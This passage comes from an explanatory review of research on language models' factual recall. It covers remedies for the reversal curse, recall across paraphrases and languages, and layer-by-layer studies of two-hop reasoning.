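To test the diagnosis, Wang and Sun built a JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture) model, which predicts the next concept instead of the next name. It learned to reverse facts, but it did worse in deeper versions and when more entities shared a name. Some of the deeper versions scored near zero when 20 entities shared each first or last name. Adding a memory layer that keeps the names apart helped a lot in this model but not in a standard transformer, which is consistent with both causes contributing. The remedy is far from practical use because the researchers had to specify where the concepts were in each sentence, and the memory layer would make learning harder when one person has two names, as Tom Cruise's mother does.

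### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary model and loss and changed only the training data, adding statements that map a person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". Surprisingly, these statements help even though they contain no information about who is married to whom.

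The explanation is which solution training settles on when many fit the data. Under the conditions of the proof, training tends towards a table of weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. For entries of a given size, this sum is lower when the rows resemble one another. With a single couple, Alice and Bob, and the relation words left out, the table has a row for reading each name and a column for predicting each name. The value of the untrained cell, for reading Bob and predicting Alice, is x.

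If the model trains only on the step from Alice to Bob, the table has rows (0, 1) and (x, 0). Its nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. With the identity statements, the rows become (1, 1) and (x, 1). The nuclear norm is now about 2.24 when x = 0 but only 2 when x = 1, so the solution with the smaller norm includes the reverse fact. The relation word, "husband" or "wife", then shifts the prediction towards one person or the other. Ma and colleagues proved the full result for a one-layer transformer, assuming that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

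The experiment on a real model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion parameters) and 100 randomly matched couples. For each couple, the training set contained the question "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times. It also contained "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice", and "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob". When asked for the wife of Bob, the trained model was right nearly 50% of the time, compared with about 0% after training on the forward fact alone. Results were similar for parents and children.

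This success depends heavily on the setup. When the researchers replaced the question about the wife of Alice's husband with the plainer "The name of Alice is?", the model never learned the reverse fact, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was close to 100% when one-token numbers were used in place of names, but only 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. The main results use the weight decay that gave the highest accuracy.

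The working recipe is also less trivial than the phrase "Bob is Bob" suggests. It trains the model to predict "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife, with "Alice's husband" in place of Bob's name. Even so, the model can often name Alice when given Bob's name, although his name never comes before hers in the training texts. At least for 100 couples with short names, this result refutes Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that left-to-right models cannot do this, "period".

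### Reading the text backwards

A more obvious remedy is to train on reversed text as well. When a commenter suggested this in the 2023 online debate, Nanda agreed that it should work but called it "side-stepping the problem", because the interesting question was whether a model could work out one direction from the other by itself. That objection hardly matters to someone who only wants the right answers.

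Olga Golovneva and colleagues tried the idea in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained their models on every text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order, and the models still predicted from left to right. Reversing word by word turns the Tom Cruise sentence into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary is mother's Cruise Tom". Keeping names intact gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". In both versions the son's name comes after the mother's, so the model is also trained to predict the son from the mother.

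Keeping names intact makes a large difference when training text is reversed. On a task with invented symbols, word-by-word reversal raised reverse accuracy from 0% to 95.8% for two-word names, but only to 2.0% for five-word names. The model had learned the names backwards and could not put their words back in order. Reversal that kept names whole reached 100% at every name length. Cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order also reached 100%, provided the chunks could be as long as the names.

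The method also worked on invented celebrities. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on sentences that put the name before the description, then gave it the description and asked for the name. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0%, while reversing the text in random chunks scored 99%. When the training sentences put the description first and the model had to produce it from the name, random chunks scored 70%. Reversing word by word while keeping names whole scored only 6%, because it scrambles long phrases such as descriptions.

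The gains were much smaller for real facts learned in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens in both directions, named a parent's celebrity child on the first try 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens only forwards. Training on reversed text did little harm to other abilities. On a set of standard benchmarks, the random-chunk model averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for the two-trillion-token model and 47.5% for one trained on the same text only forwards.

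Reverse training doesn't make a fact available from every starting point either. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests on invented biographies, it raised recall of a person's full name from 0% to about 99% when the question gave all six attributes, but recall stayed at 0% when the question gave only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, and the model seems to learn to predict it from all of them together.

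### Filling in blanks

Masked training hides some of the words in a text, and the model has to restore them from the words on both sides. If a sentence names Tom Cruise and his mother, and "Tom Cruise" is hidden, the model must work out the son from the mother.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared next-token training with training on blanks in GLM, a model that supports both. They used Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people, with the name before the description. When tested on giving the name from the description, the two sizes of GLM scored 0% after next-token training, but 88% and 74% after training on blanks. This is strong evidence that the type of training is responsible, because the starting models and the facts were the same. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama, which normally reads only from left to right,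 to train on blanks using the text on both sides, and its score rose from 0% to about 70%.

The benefit did not carry over to every test. When the training sentences put the description first, the adapted Llama gave the right description a higher probability but hardly ever wrote it correctly. Training on ordinary maths problems with the same method raised accuracy only slightly, from 5.3% to 6.5%, on problems worked backwards from the answer.

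Diffusion language models learn to restore text in which anywhere from a few to all of the tokens are masked, and they write by starting from blanks and filling them in over several rounds. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) noticed a gap in the usual explanation of why this helps with reverse questions. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches the model to fill a blank before B, but a reverse question puts the blank after B, an arrangement the model wasn't trained on.

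Their answer separates what the model stores from how it finds it. In a one-layer model, a word B at position j adds

α_ij Y_AB

to the score for A at a blank in position i. The stored number Y_AB says how strongly B suggests A, wherever the two words stand. The attention weight α_ij says how much the blank at i draws on the word at j, and this does depend on position. Training with the blank before B raises Y_AB, and a blank after B can use the same number as long as attention still reaches B.

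This works only if the model's method of marking positions doesn't change the stored number, so Jeon and colleagues compared several methods. They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in a fixed order and tested them with the order swapped. With sequences of ten symbols, a method that attaches a position to each word scored 11.5%. RoPE, the relative method that most current models use, scored 43.1%, and ALiBi, which only adjusts attention for distance, scored 99.8%. A left-to-right model scored 0%. These results fit the theory well, but the task is easier than reversing a real fact. The letters were unrelated, so the model never had to turn "mother" into "son", and Jeon and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain how a model learns that step.

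Diffusion models still often fail to reverse real relations. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, but only 25% or 47% of the reverse ones, depending on the wording. On companies and their chief executives, it scored 84% on the direct question and about 0.3% on the reverse.

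He and colleagues name three causes of failures on reverse questions: the model recalls multi-token names in pieces, the training statements all run one way, and those statements don't spell out how a relation connects to its inverse. Answers such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn illustrate the first cause. They attribute the collapse on reverse questions about companies to imbalanced data in that field. Shared surnames may have made the questions about parents easier, since a model asked for a child of Manny De La Garza can guess the surname, but it can seldom guess a company from its chief executive's name.

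Their remedy hides whole names and adds the reversed form of 200 facts, along with exercises on inverse relations. It raised the 47% to 50% and the 0.3% to just under 3%. The model had now seen some facts in reverse, so gains of this size don't necessarily mean that it had become better at reversing facts. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a remaining problem of access, in which a diffusion model can represent the reverse prediction, but an update fitted to one way of asking may still have no effect when the question starts from the other end.

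### One fact or two entries?

A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact that it can retrieve from either end, or two separate associations that happen to agree. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They tested BERT-style masking, in which the model sees the text on both sides of a blank, and a variant for left-to-right models, in which a copy of the sentence with blanks comes before the full sentence. The training sets included the test facts only in the forward direction, and other facts in both directions. They call the first entity in a forward fact, A, the source.

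| Reversal test | BERT-style masking | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. The model could still see A and B together, and it still had to fill in other blanks, but it never had to produce A from B. That alone removed every correct reverse answer. (The first two columns don't give a fair comparison of the methods on the lower two rows, because the masked model there was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right one was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.)

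A second experiment found the same dependence in the forward direction. When training never hid B, the masked model could not complete "A is …" with B. If a word is always visible in training, the model learns to use it to predict other words but doesn't learn to give it as an answer.

The models had also learned more than an association between A and B. When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave them B in a false frame, such as "glon are more dangerous than …", the models never completed it with A (here "femp"), which association alone would have produced.

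They then looked for a shared fact inside the models by recording feed-forward activity at the point where the model gives its answer, once for the forward question and once for the reverse, and measuring the angle between the two patterns. If both questions used one stored fact, the patterns should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. Averaged over 20 facts, they remained far apart. This is weaker evidence than the masking results, because one pattern has to produce B and the other has to produce A, so they would differ somewhat even if both came from a single record.

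The patterns for a fact and its reverse can be far apart but still related in a regular way, for example if the same shift always leads from one to the other. To look for such a relationship, the researchers subtracted the pattern for each reverse fact from the pattern for its forward fact. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. For the left-to-right models, the probe could not distinguish a fact's own reverse from an unrelated fact. For the BERT-style models, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

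Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. This is compatible with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe, because their number Y_AB covers only the step from B to A, whichever order the words appear in. The step from A to B depends on a different number, Y_BA.

The probe results are not conclusive on their own, because a linear probe detects only connections that a flat boundary can pick out. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a nonlinear rule might still lead from each fact to its reverse.

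## Must a fact be seen in several wordings or languages before it can be retrieved?

A model can retrieve a fact it has seen in only one wording, but only if it has also trained on varied texts or practice questions about facts of the same kind. Small models trained without either could recite biographies almost perfectly and still fail plain questions about them. Facts learned in one language carry over only partly to others, and least well between languages with different scripts.

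### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li also used their invented biographies in a companion study, *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), in which they asked only direct questions. In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, with the facts always in the same order, from birth date to employer's city. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on these texts until it could predict the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

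The test conditions favoured the model, since it had gone through the test people's biographies hundreds of times and had learned from fine-tuning what the questions look like. It answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning set correctly, but only 9.7% of those about the test people. A model more than five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

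Accuracy rose steeply when the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words. When the employer always comes fifth, next-token training raises

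P(employer | name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study)

but the question requires P(employer | name). Either set of clues picks out one person, so the model can fit the training text without ever linking the employer to the name alone. The birth date came straight after the name, and the model gave it correctly for 33% of the test people, far more often than most other attributes.

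Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with a linear probe. They ran each biography through the trained model, stopped just before each attribute, and trained a simple classifier to read all six attributes from the model's activations. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer almost every time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier stops. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified all six attributes nearly perfectly at the first stop, where the model had seen little more than the name. For a second probe, they gave the model only the name. This probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions.

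In another version, the birth date always came before the birth city, while the rest of the order varied. The classifier identified the birth city much better once the birth date had appeared. So the model had tied the birth city to the birth date instead of to the person.

Masked training helps with some reverse questions but does not remove this problem. A model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained to fill in hidden words did well on birth dates and fields of study but poorly on most other attributes. A hidden "Bellevue" is easy to guess from the "WA" next to it, so training does little to link the city to the person.

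### Facts that appear in only one wording

The model could learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if its training data also included varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to learn from the varied biographies to attach attributes to names in general. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra texts have to resemble the single biographies.

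Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing the questions into pretraining also worked. A model trained from the start on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. However, questions made up most of the training entries, a much higher share than in real pretraining, and the model learned the answers from the questions before it connected them to the biographies.

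These results come from small models trained on very regular texts. They make it plausible that a large language model can answer questions about an obscure footballer because it has seen many differently written texts about famous ones, but they don't measure how often this happens. Varied wording also doesn't fix the failure to recall facts in reverse, since paraphrases did not help the models Berglund and colleagues tested.

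### Rewriting the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a language model rewrite important but rare texts before pretraining. They thought a small model would be enough, because rewriting a text doesn't require knowledge of the facts in it. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text, combines this kind of rewriting with quality filtering. *Canon Layers at Scale* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) cites Nvidia's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Across ten benchmarks, models trained on Nemotron-CC scored on average 3 points higher than those trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, two collections that are heavily filtered but not rewritten.

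That is a large gain for the same amount of training, but the filtering differs as well as the rewriting, so the comparison can't say how much each contributed. An average over ten benchmarks also says little about whether a model can retrieve a particular fact. (Models trained on this text still could not reliably join two facts without writing out the steps, as the next section describes.)

Synthetic continued pretraining applies the same idea to teaching an existing model a small set of documents. In the EntiGraph method, a language model lists the people, places and things in the documents, then writes new texts about how they are related. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), GPT-4 expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. Llama 3 8B then trained on the result and answered questions about the documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this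 training gave 80% of the improvement the model gets from having the documents available when it answers. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents soon brought little further benefit.

Reaching the 80% took 350 synthetic tokens for every original one. That ratio is practical for a company's manuals, but it would turn a trillion tokens of web text into 350 trillion. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Some of the gain also came from GPT-4, which had the documents in its prompt and could spell out connections that the smaller model then only had to store.

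A rewriting model can also add false details. Allen-Zhu and Li asked Llama for a short biography of Nicole Kevin Pratt, an invented person, and supplied her education, birthplace, birthday and employer. The output added a vice-presidency, a husband and three children. Such additions were harmless in an experiment about invented people, and a prompt that asks for a faithful rewording should produce fewer of them. But they would be hard to find among billions of rewritten pages.

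Different versions of a fact can also compete for space in a small model. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, a number chosen to make it hard to store all the facts. Models trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in biography form. When the training set also contained the same facts as questions and answers, recall in biography form fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100%.

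Howe and Wingate also tried giving each format its own set of tokens, which kept the two from sharing anything. Recall in biography form was then 51.5%, higher than when the formats shared tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing questions into training helped, but they tested the models on questions, while Howe and Wingate measured how well the biographies were retained, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A model with spare capacity might not face the same trade-off.

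### Does the wording of the question still matter?

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2020 and 2021 that found early language models could contradict themselves when given sentences with the same meaning. It also cites later work that found models' answers varied with the form of the prompt.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that wording had a small effect on accuracy in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They tested seven 572-million-parameter models on 500 facts, with five wordings for each type of fact. The models had to rate a correct sentence against four false ones. For any one model, accuracy differed by at most 5.2 points between wordings.

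The average scores are reassuring, but they don't show whether a model gets the same facts right in each wording. It could get half of the 500 facts right in one wording and the other half in another. Choosing among five given answers is also easier than producing one. Howe and Wingate cite a 2026 finding that leading models can complete many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but fail when asked about the same facts in questions.

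Some apparent sensitivity to wording is probably due to chance. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question repeatedly and got different answers each time. Researchers comparing two wordings would therefore have to test each one several times before attributing a difference in answers to the wording.

### Asking in another language

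The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German. German-language websites mention this often, but websites in other languages hardly ever do. Goldman and colleagues built the ECLeKTic test from facts like this to find out whether a model that learned a fact in one language can give it in another.

The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Google's Gemini model wrote them, and people checked the questions and their translations. The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The transfer score covers only the questions a model answers correctly in the language of the article, and is the percentage of those that it also answers correctly in a given language. The overall score is the percentage of all questions that it answers correctly in both languages.

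| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

When asked in another language, the best models of early 2025 failed to give about a third of the facts they had given correctly in the original language. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 gave more facts correctly, but above 14 billion parameters the share they could also give in another language grew only slowly.

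A fact can appear in the training text even if the Wikipedia article is missing. If the fact did appear in other languages, the true rate of transfer is lower than the rate in the table. But the score also counts some losses that have nothing to do with language, which makes transfer look worse than it is. A model that answers a German question correctly eight times out of ten would score only 80% if it were asked again in German.

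Hints about where to find the fact helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, a little. It scored 34.5% overall with the question alone. A hint to use knowledge from other languages raised the score only to 35.3%, naming the right language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title raised it to 47.4%. When the prompt included the opening of the article in its original language, the score was 94.3%. The model could therefore read one language and answer in another, but it had trouble retrieving the fact from its weights.

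Piratla and colleagues found that the gap remained in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, later models that can think before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five openly available thinking models on ECLeKTic and on MultiLoKo, a similar test in 31 languages. They used regression to separate the effects of script, language family, question difficulty and each model's reading ability in each language. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 points on one test and 13 on the other. Once they accounted for script, whether the two languages were related, or even the same, made no significant difference.

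The effect of script is easy to confuse with the effect of translation quality. A rare Serbian name may have several spellings in Japanese, and the translated question may use one that no reader would recognise. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their regression.

### Unsure or ignorant?

Piratla and colleagues argue that the models usually have the fact in the second language too, but with less confidence. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right founding year for Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, when asked in Hindi (1992). In other languages its answers were scattered but averaged close to 1992.

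They then asked each ECLeKTic question ten times per language, converted the answers to numerical representations, and compared the averages across languages. The averages moved closer together as the number of tries grew, and for about 90% of the questions they ended up no further apart than correct answers in different languages normally are. Lynn Chua and colleagues had devised a second test in 2024 to look for knowledge barriers between languages, using multiple-choice exam questions with the question and the options in different languages. About 95% of the questions on that test met the same standard. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points, which is hard to explain if the facts were unavailable.

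The example of the year is less convincing because a model that merely recognised the name as that of a modern Indian organisation would also guess somewhere near 1992. Piratla and colleagues suppose that a model without the fact would guess anywhere between 1500 BC and 2024. They also found that the gap shrinks when a model is very confident of the answer in the original language. That fits their account, but the facts a model is most confident about probably also appeared in several languages in its training data.

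### Controlling what the model has seen

Experiments that control the training text avoid this uncertainty and show much less transfer. Oji and colleagues continued training a small English model on Persian web text. In one version, they removed every Persian sentence that named the subject of a test fact, so the model could have learned the fact only from English.

When trained on the full Persian text, the model chose the right answer in Persian from five similar candidates 46.6% of the time. Removing the sentences about the subjects from the training text lowered this to 32.4%, while removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower it. The original English model, which had no Persian training, scored 26.0%, so knowledge from English may have added about 6 points. Transfer was better for subjects that appeared often in the English text, but even for the most frequent ones it fell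 far short of direct training in Persian.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a text in one language is worth in another. They trained models from scratch on two languages and inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as that Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language A to

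accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of appearances in the two languages. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of a text in B for answering in A. It would be 100% if the language made no difference.

In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a text in one language helped the model retrieve a fact in the other only 0.9% as much as a text in that other language did, averaged over both directions. About a hundred texts in one language were therefore as useful as one in the other. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters. These estimates come from fitting a straight line, which is crude because the first few appearances of a fact teach more than later ones, but a better curve is unlikely to raise 1% to anything close to 100%.

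To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, so "apple" was represented by different tokens in each copy. Knowledge learned in one copy did not transfer to the other, even at 7 billion parameters. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer, even without any difference in grammar or culture. This would explain why script matters so much, since languages with the same script share many tokens.

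Replacing each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the value of a text in the other language from 0.9% to 12.6%. With Russian, the value rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. With a shuffled dictionary the figure was only 3.0%, so the shared tokens must also have the same meaning. Most of the gap remains, and the method makes Arabic texts about 30% longer for the model.

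### Shared concepts, separate facts

This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that models use the same internal concepts for different languages. Bandarkar and colleagues and Piratla and colleagues both cite several studies that found these shared concepts, and both groups expected them to make knowledge available in every language.

Behaviour with documents in the prompt supports the idea of shared concepts. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages, with the needed fact in only one of them. GPT-5.5 and four other large models did about equally well whichever of the two languages the question was in. (When the articles contradicted each other, the answers tended to follow the one in the language of the question.)

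But a model that shares concepts across languages may not share facts across them. In the experiment with two copies of English, Gaber and colleagues found that the model had learned the same structure twice, arranging the words of each copy in a similar pattern without placing matching words near each other. Matching answers don't prove that a fact is shared either, because knowledge that seems consistent across languages is often stored twice, as *Skill Issue* (2026) notes from earlier work.

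Models may fail to share facts across languages partly because they don't recognise rare names in another script. Reading a Hindi article mostly requires common words, which a model has seen in many texts. To recall a fact, the model must connect the name in the question to what it learned, and it may have seen that name almost only in Hindi script. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting the model's thinking with the name in its original script. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose by 2.1 points when the question used a different script from the original and by 0.5 points when it used the same one. The larger gain across scripts fits the explanation, but it closes only a small part of a gap of 12 or 13 points. Training two models to consider how a name might have been transliterated also brought modest gains.

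A model can keep a shared representation of both languages if it starts training with one. Howe and Wingate, who also worked with copies of English, gave matching words identical representations before training, then let those representations change independently. The model learned as efficiently as one trained on a single copy. When Gaber and colleagues did the same, a text in one copy helped the model learn the other copy 78.6% as much as a text in that other copy did. Without matching representations at the start, it did not help at all.

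## Can a model compare or combine facts that it can recite?

A language model can often recite two facts and still fail to compare or combine them, unless it writes them down before answering. Small models trained on invented facts sometimes do no better than guessing. Larger models have improved a lot. In a test from January 2026, the best model answered 60% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, without writing out any reasoning first, while GPT-4 answered about 10%.

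### Years, months and rankings

Allen-Zhu and Li tested simple operations on facts from the invented biographies they had used to study recall. Most of these tests used models that had trained on five varied biographies per person and could give nearly every birth date and 98% of the fields of study, so missing facts could not explain any failures.

Models even had trouble giving part of a fact. A model could answer "October 2, 1996" when asked for a birth date, yet get the year wrong when asked for the year alone. The biographies gave dates in the American order, so the model had learned to predict the year after the month and day. Order also mattered for pairs of facts. When the biographies always put the employer before the employer's city, a fine-tuned model could name the employer and then the city, but did far worse if it had to name the city first.

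For the other operations, the researchers fine-tuned models on questions about some people and tested them on others. One group of models learned to answer immediately, while another also saw examples that gave the relevant facts before the answer, as in "October; September. No." For questions about fields of study, they gave each of 100 fields an arbitrary rank.

| Question | People in fine-tuning | Guessing | Answer at once | Facts written first |
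|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was A born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Was A born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born later in the year than B? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% |
| Was A born later in the year than B? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does A's field rank above B's? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How many ranks apart are the two fields? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

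The models did learn to sort months into even and odd, but very inefficiently. After training on 10,000 examples, they still got a quarter of the answers wrong, even though there are only twelve months. Results were much worse for comparing fields of study, where a larger model trained on more than 2.5 million examples barely beat guessing.

The models in the last column had practised both ways of answering, because only half of their training examples included the facts. Such a model ranked the two fields correctly 99.6% of the time when it wrote them down first, but only 55.0% of the time when it didn't. Its weights therefore held both people's fields and the whole ranking, but it couldn't use them together without writing the fields down. It could also give the number that stood for a single person's field with 90.7% accuracy, so the difficulty lay in comparing two people.

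In 2023, GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It knew the birth dates of 99% of the people in the test, but when it was asked to say immediately which of two people born between 1900 and 1950 was older, it was right 71.1% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy was 52.3%. Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from that decade. Birth dates within a decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

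When the prompt contained two numbers up to 12, GPT-4 could tell at once whether their sum was even. So it could carry out this kind of operation without writing anything down, as long as it didn't have to recall the numbers first.

### A two-hop question, layer by layer

A two-hop question relies on two facts, (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), where e₂ is the unnamed bridge entity and each r is a relation such as "spouse". The question gives e₁ and both relations, and the answer is e₃.

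Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The song "Imagine" is e₁, the bridge entity e₂ is John Lennon, and the answer e₃ is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes to look for such entities inside six open models. This method copies the activations at one word and one layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe them. If the model then writes "John Lennon", the activations held enough information to identify him.

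In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, a typical correct answer takes shape in three steps:

1. At the word "Imagine", the early layers look up the performer. The bridge entity becomes readable there at about layer 9.
2. Attention carries information about the performer to the last word of the question, "is".
3. At "is", later layers look up the performer's spouse. The answer becomes readable at about layer 14, and the remaining layers turn it into output.

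The layer numbers are averages over only the questions where Patchscopes found the name. It found the bridge entity for 46% of the correctly answered questions and the answer for 74%.

This order suggests how a model can recite both facts and still fail to combine them. Suppose the feed-forward entry leading from John Lennon to Yoko Ono is in layer 10. With the prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name is there from the first layer, so the model can use the entry. With the two-hop question, the model may not identify Lennon until layer 12, which is too late to use the entry in layer 10, and the later layers may not hold the fact.

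When Llama 3 8B could recite both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 12 instead of layer 9. That fits the explanation, but two of the six models showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with an intervention they call back-patching. They ran a question through the model and saved the activations at one word from a later layer. Then they ran the question again, put the saved activations into an earlier layer, and let the model continue from there. If the model had identified the bridge entity only in a late layer, this sends the entity back through the layers that may hold the second fact. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word.

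The researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be luck, and those percentages are better read as an upper limit on how many failures come from late arrival. Back-patching also isn't a practical remedy, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work for a given question.

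### Can the answer appear before the bridge entity?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models work through the facts in order. They used Patchscopes on questions that join two, three or four facts. If a model finds each entity from the one before, the first bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the answer often became readable first. Among questions where both were readable, this happened in 37% of those with two facts, 46% with three and 70% with four.

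Their explanation is that a model recalls many likely entities at once instead of following a single chain. Together, the words of the question can make the answer more probable before the model has identified the bridge entity. Later attention layers then select the answer from the recalled entities. On this view, back-patching works because it gives the early layers more information related to the answer. Back-patching should help under either account, so its success doesn't show which one is correct.

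The evidence for inversion is strongest for long chains. On two-fact questions, Llama 3 8B followed the expected order on average, with the bridge entity readable from layer 4.6 and the answer from layer 10.1. On four-fact questions, the answer came first, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6. But Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where it often produces names of countries and cities that may match an answer by chance. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the descriptions least related to the questions, the two four-fact averages were almost the same (5.8 and 5.9). GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, showed no inversion in its averages. The results still make it doubtful that models always work in sequence, though they may often do so.

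A readable answer may also have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, the researchers disturbed activations at different words and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability more than disturbing them at e₁, the name the question starts from. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing them at the end lowered it much less than disturbing them at e₁. A direct route to the answer therefore seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker model.

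Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that a single model can either work out the intermediate result first or go directly to the answer. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in its middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, no sign of the director appeared, even when the year was right. The model tended to take the direct route on tasks where roughly the same shift in its numerical representations led from every input to its answer. Which route it took had little to do with how often it was right.

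### Facts from separate documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on invented facts, because nobody can be sure that a model hasn't seen the combined answer in training when the facts are real. For example, one document might name a person's wife and another might say where she was born. The model learned the facts and could combine them if it wrote out its reasoning. It failed completely when it had to name the wife's birthplace without writing out its reasoning first.

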